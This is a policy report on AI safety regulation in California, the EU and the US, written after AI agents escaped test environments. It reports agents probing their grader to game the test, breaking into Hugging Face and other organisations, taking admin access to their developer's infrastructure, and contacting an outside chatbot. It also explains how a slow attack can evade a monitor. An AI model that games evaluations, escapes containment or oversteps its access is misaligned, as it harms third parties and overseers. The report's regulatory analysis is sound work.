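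Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face's investigators had thought they were after the benchmark's solutions. Their conclusion is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests. Storing the answers more securely would deal with stolen solutions, but agents that study their graders could distort the results of many different tests. These agents had found a way to produce the required proof of success within hours, but did not use it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had never built that check, so the cheat could have led OpenAI to record passes on impossible tasks.

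The investigation had limits, most of which OpenAI set. The company chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, although Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine earlier incidents in training, how OpenAI had handled its own inquiry, or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

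Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the report but told Mission Local that it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". The investigators had shown how the agents behaved but had not looked at what managers knew or whether they should have stopped the tests earlier. Those questions became the subject of a lawsuit.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

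Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. No court has ruled on his allegations.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which in California means conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

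Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53, although that act bans misleading safety statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law covers any deceptive business practice, so Bonta does not have to show that OpenAI's statements concerned catastrophic risk or its safety framework. That law also treats a practice as "unlawful" if it violates another statute, so Bonta could in principle cite a violation of SB 53 to support his case, but the reports describe no such argument.

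According to IBTimes UK, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. If both figures are right and refer to the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported roughly a third of these incidents. The higher figure does not mean that agents carried out 80 successful attacks.

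The complaint also alleges that, in other incidents, agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June and gained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Bonta argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws (his office, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, CBS News reported.

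The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

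OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. Other companies do share the problem, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta's office has also been examining Anthropic. But similar trouble at other companies does not settle whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate or its public statements true.

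### Reporting an incident before anyone is hurt

A threshold based on harm makes the duty to report depend partly on luck. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find clues about their test there. If they had interfered with a hospital's computers on the way and injured a patient, OpenAI would have had to report the same loss of control, but the state would have learned of it only after someone had been hurt.

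Regulators could also count near misses, and 80 incidents at one company could reveal a trend within a year or two. They could see whether agents were escaping more often, how long companies took to notice, and whether the same weakness recurred. They would need a stable definition of a near miss and a rough count of each company's tests, since a company that doubles its testing may have more incidents without becoming more careless.

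The case for a high threshold is that a small office with limited time could miss an urgent warning among dozens of trivial ones. Wider reporting duties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found break-ins in its own tests only after it searched old records in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and a company that expected a penalty or bad publicity for each discovery might not search. A rule for near misses would therefore work better if it punished concealment and treated prompt reports leniently.

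On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was the first major AI company to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's definition, which covers conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" makes the test depend on what a model did and might have caused, so no injury or billion-dollar loss is necessary.

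The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack but not some of the other incidents in the state's complaint. It would exclude the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, for example, because that would not have compromised an outside party. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of developers' internal controls, but as a security measure outside its definition of a serious incident. In the published wording, OpenAI also asks for monitoring, but a duty to monitor helps the state only if the developer must report what it finds.

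California does not appear to have amended SB 53's definition by the time it sued. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two other AI laws on 9 September, which create a framework for independent audits and a registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. His spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would at least have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers' safety practices.

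### When the test is the source of the danger

Capability evaluations carry a risk that document reviews do not, because evaluators often remove the protections customers would encounter to find out the most a model can do. Nobody knows how strong the containment needs to be until the results come in. Lindsay told legislators that the July runs took place without the classifiers that normally stop OpenAI's models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. The agents included an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and their task was to break into software.

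Anthropic's experience shows that a test can also do harm when the model does not escape. Kyla Guru, a cyber policy manager at Anthropic, said at the California hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its model Claude entered the systems of real organisations. An outside partner had run the evaluation and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, and the real organisations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets. Guru said that Claude did not break out of anything, used very basic techniques and affected no customer data. According to CalMatters' transcript, she also said that one of the models involved was below the frontier. SB 53 does not require developers to report incidents with such models.

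*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) dates the misconfigured tests back to April, so some of the breaches may have gone unnoticed for months. Meta also disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. METR called for companies to log such events and allow independent inquiries into the worst of them. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

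Lindsay concluded that AI companies need "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but there is a good argument for it. The models would have had the same abilities if nobody had measured them, and might have shown them for the first time in a customer's network. Less testing would not remove the danger from internal use either, because some of OpenAI's incidents happened during training rather than testing.

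Even if that argument is accepted, it remains unclear how realistic the tests should be. Guru said that Anthropic tries to make its evaluations realistic because customers' models have internet access, and a test in a sealed network may miss what a model would do online. After the breaches, Anthropic paused evaluations with open internet access while it built better monitoring. OpenAI stopped the evaluations involved and redesigned its test environment. Both companies accepted slower or less informative testing to reduce the risk of another attack, although SB 53 did not require them to.

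A government that requires more safety tests will therefore increase the amount of dangerous testing, unless it sets rules for containment. Those rules would need to cover external evaluators as well as developers, because the mistake in Anthropic's case was in a partner's setup and SB 53 places duties only on developers. Compliance-based rules could then reduce a danger that safety research creates. An inspector does not need to understand a model to check whether a practice network connects to the internet, whether someone is watching the run, and whether it stops automatically when an agent leaves the permitted area.

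An incident in Bonta's complaint suggests why the automatic stop matters. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, which would be a large improvement on July, when agents had used their message board for days. But according to the complaint, nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, though the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have.

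## The European Union's AI Act: paperwork for products, evaluations for the largest models

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's officials had no right to test the models involved. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, gained that right on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack. The Commission can also interview a developer's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Both powers come from the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which uses both approaches to regulation. The Act requires evaluations of the largest models but relies on the seller's own tests and files for most other products it regulates closely.

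### High-risk products and the seller's own file

The Act treats an AI system as *high-risk* if its purpose is sensitive, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety part of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, such as many medical devices. Before selling hiring software, a company must set up a risk management process. The company lists the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as unfairly low scores for older applicants, and takes steps to reduce them. It tests the software against metrics and thresholds it chose in advance, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

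The company then writes technical documentation on the design, the training data and the test results. Next, the product goes through a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that it meets the law's requirements. For hiring software, the company does this check itself by reviewing its quality system and documents. It signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that many European products carry, and registers the software in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to run the software before it goes on sale.

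A medical device gets more scrutiny because its maker needs approval from a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products.

| | Hiring software | Medical device containing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests it before sale | The seller | The maker, and the notified body if the maker's tests do not satisfy it |
| Who reviews the file before sale | The seller | The notified body |
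| Who can inspect it after sale | National authorities, which can demand documents and, as a last resort, source code | The same |

This is mostly compliance-based regulation, although a careful company may run good tests to produce the required documents. The harms it addresses, such as an unfair rejection or a wrong diagnosis, usually affect people one at a time. Software that helps keep electricity or water supplies safe is an exception, because a failure could cause very large damage. The Act classifies this software as high-risk but still lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment alone.

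None of these duties applies yet. The rules for sensitive uses were due to start in August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, nobody can measure whether the duties make products safer.

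### Four duties for the largest models

The rules for the largest general-purpose models already apply, although models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The rules cover models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that three models exceed California's threshold and about 15 more fall between the two thresholds. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use, so the estimates may miss some models.

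Article 55 of the Act requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It gives few details and lets a company do the evaluation itself.

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that a developer that does not sign must demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

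The Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company itself defines tiers of danger and decides which it will accept. It promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, so its assessment can block a release. It also sends a report on the assessment to the Commission's AI Office.

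Evaluators should see much more than the answers a customer would see. Kodama and Chen list access to the model's written reasoning, the numbers it computes internally, and versions with most safeguards removed, as long as this does not compromise security. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. METR and Redwood's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, although their task was to explain one event.

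Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test each new model. According to CSIS, a company can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model whose risks the company has already found acceptable, or if it cannot find adequate experts. The exception for similar models saves effort on a smaller or cheaper version of a product that evaluators have already examined. A new flagship model is usually more capable than the last, so it should rarely qualify, but the company is the first to judge whether it does.

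| Subject | What the Code asks for | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Assess the four named risks | Whether other risks are serious enough to add |
| Thresholds | Define tiers and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Where to draw the line |
| Evaluations | Test the model with adequate staff and computing power | Which tests to run |
| Evaluators' access | Adequate access, information and time | What is adequate, since twenty business days is a recommendation |
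| Outside evaluation | Independent evaluators for each new model | Whom to choose, and whether an exception applies |
| Security | Protection at least against insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state | How far to protect the model against state attackers |
| Serious incidents | A report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Very little |

The Code's incident rules are stricter than California's. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody was hurt. Californian officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below their law's threshold, but a similar attack by a model on sale in Europe would probably meet the Code's.

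### What the Commission can do with a dangerous model

The AI Office can demand information from these developers, evaluate their models itself, and order them to act. An order could require better safeguards or, in an extreme case, a model's withdrawal from the European market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as escalating steps.

These powers partly make up for the weakness of company-set thresholds, which SB 53 leaves in place. The Commission can test a model and conclude that the danger is too high, even if the company's framework permits it. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the model stays on the market until the Commission has enough evidence to intervene.

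Under the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the European Commission can require access to a model's weights and source code, the computers that run it, and tools for changing the system's state during an evaluation. This access may go beyond what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the developer could see which questions the Commission asked and train its next model to answer them well.

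The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous twelve months. This guards against conflicts of interest but could make experts harder to recruit, because people often learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that build them.

If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can block a model's sale based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. Ordinarily, the developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the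 law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can also fine a developer for blocking an evaluation, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.

### A small office and a slow start

The AI Office has few people for this work. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In July, The Next Web put the unit responsible for the new powers at 36 people. The Commission then announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies. An October AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, gives a total of about 125, so the counts probably cover different groups. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that staffing was far too low for the risks.

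The office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report. It needs them because a government evaluation run on a practice network that isn't fully isolated could lead to another attack like the Hugging Face one.

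A legal right to test a model may not secure access if another government objects. The EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. On 12 June, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access for non-US citizens. AFP reported that the EU's testing took months as a result, and an EU official admitted that the problem could recur. The Commission could fine a developer for refusing access, but a fine would not enable its staff to test the model if US law forbade the developer to give them access.

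The Commission first used its formal powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. The Commission sent one set to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, independent evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

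In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the questions to leading developers included whether their models ran in environments they could not escape. This question concerns the test setup, which California's reporting rules largely do not cover.

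By early December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to do so that month or in January, but a spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. More than four months after enforcement began, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of its three powers against the two companies.

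That pace is not unusual for a new regulator, and a badly prepared case could fail in court. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the non-profit that graded company frameworks, argued for early action in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), saying the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Politics may slow enforcement further. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google €890 million in July under its competition rules for large platforms.

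### Models that escape before release

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's attacks. It exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not extend to real-world testing, but it is unclear how that applies to a model that escapes from a test meant to be contained. The developer did not intend to test the model in the real world, but it affected other people's computers.

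The Act's text can be read either way on whether Article 55 applies before a model's release. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so a developer can argue that Article 55 does not yet apply to them. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development", and that word would have little effect if the duty began only at release.

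The Commission takes a position between these readings. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that it would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On this view, a developer with poor containment would face no duty under the Act until a model got out. California's harm-based reporting threshold has a similar problem. Benifei and three other lawmakers say that the Commission's position leaves Europeans unprotected during development.

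People familiar with the planned proceedings described a stronger argument to Bloomberg, that the attacks could show the companies had failed to assess risk properly during internal research. If the courts accept this argument, the Commission could require better containment before an escape. Otherwise, the Act will provide little protection against harm during internal use, except where a company is testing a model it already sells.

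### Does the Code turn research practice into law?

The Code asks companies to do much of what safety researchers do, such as studying a model's internal computations, testing versions without safeguards, and allowing enough time to find the model's real limits. Some safety researchers also helped write the Code. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, led the working group on technical ways to reduce risk.

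The more specific these practices are, the less legal force they have. The Act requires evaluation, but outside evaluation appears only in the Code, which Meta has not signed, and the Code only recommends the twenty days. CSIS reports that industry objected that outside evaluation went beyond the Act. A company that refused to use outside evaluators could repeat that argument in court, and the Commission would have to show that the company's own tests did not satisfy Article 55. The Code therefore gives companies a strong reason to follow these research practices, because doing so is the easiest way to show compliance, but it does not make each practice a legal duty.

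Evaluation can also become a form-filling exercise, because a legal duty to run a test does not make the test any better. A company could run a familiar set of tests on every model, hire an evaluator for four weeks, and send the AI Office a complete report with little information about the danger. Tests are especially easy to treat as a formality when models can recognise them. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models had learned to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

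Bengio answered the companies' objection by saying that they should not "grade their own homework". Independent evaluators with deep access are less likely to choose easy tests or overlook a bad result. Using them addresses conflicts of interest, though only partly if the developer chooses the evaluator. It does not help if nobody knows how to measure the danger. For that problem, the Code relies on requiring state-of-the-art evaluations, so companies have to adopt better methods as researchers develop them. Someone at the AI Office must then know the state of the art well enough to notice when a company falls behind.

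Outsiders can do little to check the reports, because companies send them to the AI Office and the Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce a risk. The closest evidence comes from the frameworks that companies publish. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that found much agreement between these frameworks and the Code. SaferAI's researchers gave even the best framework only about a third of the possible marks. These findings can both be true, because a company can cover every topic in the Code without making firm commitments on any of them.

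The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, which is easier than measuring a model's danger. Even so, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions, while Hugging Face had published detailed templates. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, and its August requests were partly an attempt to get better summaries. The replies should show whether enforcement produces better documents, but training data summaries are not evidence about safety.

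### Changed behaviour and delayed releases

The Code has probably influenced what companies write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, which is one of the Code's four risks but does not appear in SB 53. The framework has no danger tiers for manipulation, so the Code may have led OpenAI to cover the topic without setting a limit.

Companies have also shared more with officials. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer's incidents before announcing them, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. IAPP reported that OpenAI had earlier offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was resisting similar requests. These steps were voluntary, but the companies knew that the Commission would soon be able to compel them. A Commission spokesman told AFP that the rules had already forced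 companies to hand over information, but would not give details.

If a company delayed a release because its model did badly in an evaluation under the AI Act, that would be stronger evidence that the rules affect safety decisions. The best-known delays in Europe had other causes. Google held back its chatbot Bard in 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator raised privacy concerns, and Apple postponed several AI features in 2024, citing EU competition rules. In the case of Mythos, the export order came from Washington.

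Even delaying a model's release for safety reasons would do little to prevent some catastrophes if the delay applied only in Europe. Someone in another country could still use the model to develop a pathogen or attack European networks, and the developer could keep running it internally. The threat of losing European sales would reduce those risks only if it led the developer to make the model safer everywhere, or to stop working on the model until the developer could do so.

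## Independent audits: Illinois, California and the White House accord

The European Union's Code of Practice calls for independent evaluators to test each new model. American lawmakers and the White House also turned to outside reviewers in 2026, but most of their schemes let the reviewer examine a company's procedures without testing its model.

### Two jobs called auditing

Politicians and companies use the word "audit" for two kinds of check, and a company can pass one and fail the other. A conformity audit checks a company's conduct against its rules or documents, while a technical evaluation examines the model or its safeguards.

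Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to monitor every AI agent during testing with a monitoring program and to have staff review each alert within an hour. An auditor picks 200 test runs at random. The monitor was running in all of them, and staff reviewed every alert within 40 minutes, so the company passes. An evaluator then has an agent break into a neighbouring network in several hundred small steps over two days, and the monitor raises no alert. The company kept its promises, but its monitor cannot detect an attack this slow. The auditor could not have learned this from the records, because an attack that the monitor misses leaves no alert to review.

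A conformity audit can still answer important questions. The Midas Project could not tell from public documents whether OpenAI had ever placed GPT-6 Astra in one of its danger tiers for loss of control, but an auditor with access to internal records probably could. Auditors can also discover that a company skipped a promised test or left a practice network connected to the internet.

### Three American schemes

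Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The law goes further than those in California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California followed on 9 September with Senate Bill 813, which lets the state recognise expert evaluators, and Assembly Bill 1405, which regulates auditors. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

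| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Conformity audit | Technical evaluation | Could be either |
| Who must have it done | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody, but six companies have promised to |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | The developer |
| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Not specified | Not specified |
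| Who sees the result | The public and the state, with redactions | No duty to publish findings | A committee of the company's board |
| After a bad result | A possible fine if the developer broke the law or its own framework | No set consequence | The committee should ensure that the company fixes the problem |

### Illinois: an annual check on the company's promises

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely following California's SB 53, with the same kind of safety framework and similar thresholds for coverage. The main addition is the audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has met its duties to publish and follow its framework, report on each new model, and send the state summaries of risk from internal use. The auditor's report must state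 whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

None of this requires anyone to test a model. The company with the weak monitor would probably pass, unless it had promised in its framework that the monitor would catch a certain share of attacks. But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company had claimed that its monitor reliably detected break-ins, an auditor could argue that checking the claim required staging a break-in. The act does not specify how thoroughly an auditor should check such claims, and it excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

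The developer picks the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The state does not approve the choice, and the developer may keep the same auditor indefinitely or replace one it found too strict. An auditor that wants next year's contract may therefore have a reason to be lenient.

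Access could also be a problem. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act guarantees access to "materials" and does not mention interviews with staff or use of the model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks interviews matter most. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because "these auditors need access to people, primarily."

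Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with a summary and send a copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It can first remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials who ask for the report may also receive a redacted version, so they might not see all of the audit's findings.

An unfavorable audit report does not stop a release. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if a company does not get an audit or does not follow its own framework. The auditor's report could be useful evidence in such a case. If the auditor concludes that a company faithfully followed a weak framework, the Attorney General has no violation to penalize.

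### California: rules for auditors whom nobody has to hire

Of California's two laws, SB 813 covers technical evaluation. It creates the status of *independent verification organisation* for auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI model's risks and choosing how to measure them. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria by January 2028. Applicants must list the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and the agency will consider their technical staff and their independence from the companies they assess. Auditors may charge market rates but cannot accept fees that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation over problems such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

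The law states that no developer has to use one of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. A company that expects a bad result can avoid it by not commissioning an evaluation. The organisations must report to the legislature every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found in any particular model.

Earlier drafts gave companies a reason to take part. One draft would have let approved organisations certify models and withdraw certification from any that stopped meeting their requirements. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive.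 Fewer companies may volunteer, but they have less to gain from finding the most lenient auditor.

AB 1405 regulates the people who carry out "covered AI audits". SB 813 defines these as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which makes them conformity audits. An earlier draft of SB 813 instead defined them as checks on whether the model itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability and the like.

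By January 2029, the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry, and from then on only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the Attorney General, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors cannot audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier draft also required them to wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company, but the final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

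Business groups objected that the registry came too early. According to the meeting-summary service Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators considering an earlier draft that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, so a registry would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". SB 813 partly addresses her objection by requiring the agency to set up working groups on standards, which could finish before the registry opens. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of the 2025 draft at $5 million to $10 million a year.

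Illinois requires audits of frontier developers but has no registry of approved auditors. California will have such a registry, but its law does not require frontier developers to hire anyone on it.

### The White House accord's four layers

The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promises to put in place.

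1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
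4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people in the other three layers and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer covers conduct that occurs before a model reaches any customer, like that of OpenAI's agents in July. SB 53 has no comparable requirement to prevent such conduct. How much the third layer adds depends on what "as intended" means. The wording would allow an auditor either to confirm that the monitor in the earlier example is running and that staff answer its alerts, or to stage a slow break-in to see whether the monitor detects it.

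The accord contains no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, as the National Law Review points out, so companies and their auditors will have to settle these between them. It also does not create a common auditor appointed by the government, according to Kumari, in *US AI accord*. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards. They do not have to publish the audit reports, so outsiders may not even learn which of the six have hired an auditor.

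Supporters see the flexibility as a strength. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that companies can adapt their controls as the technology changes and avoid the problems of government licensing. It adds that the promises may not be entirely voluntary once companies make them, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly promised these controls and did not provide them. It would be much easier to prove that a company had hired no auditor than that its controls were not "robust", the accord's word.

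The institute also asks who decides whether controls are robust, whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action, and what happens if a new developer never signs. The board committee is another weak point because directors may have to choose between delaying a valuable product and accepting a risk an auditor identified, and the accord does not specify when they must delay.

The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed mandatory independent audits, but none of those bills had become law when Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, reviewed American AI rules after the accord. Illinois will let companies follow a federal regime instead of its own if the federal regime requires equivalent audits and incident reports. The accord would almost certainly not qualify, because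 it is not legally binding.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 12 September, two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow how fast they improve their models and embed outside evaluators to confirm the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in September 2026.

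Confirming a slowdown is a conformity audit, since the evaluator checks whether a company is doing what it said it would. But an evaluator with the same access as the company's risk team should also be able to test models, including ones that only employees use. No law in Illinois or California guarantees that access. As Krywko describes the promise, evaluators could publish a bad result but could not stop a release. The promise is also voluntary, so the company can decide whom to let in and when to end the arrangement.

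Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects evaluators to go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. The danger is real, but he also advises that auditors need access to people, so some closeness is unavoidable. Evaluators who visit for only a week would form fewer friendships but would probably miss more problems. Replacing embedded evaluators every year or so might be a reasonable compromise, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems again.

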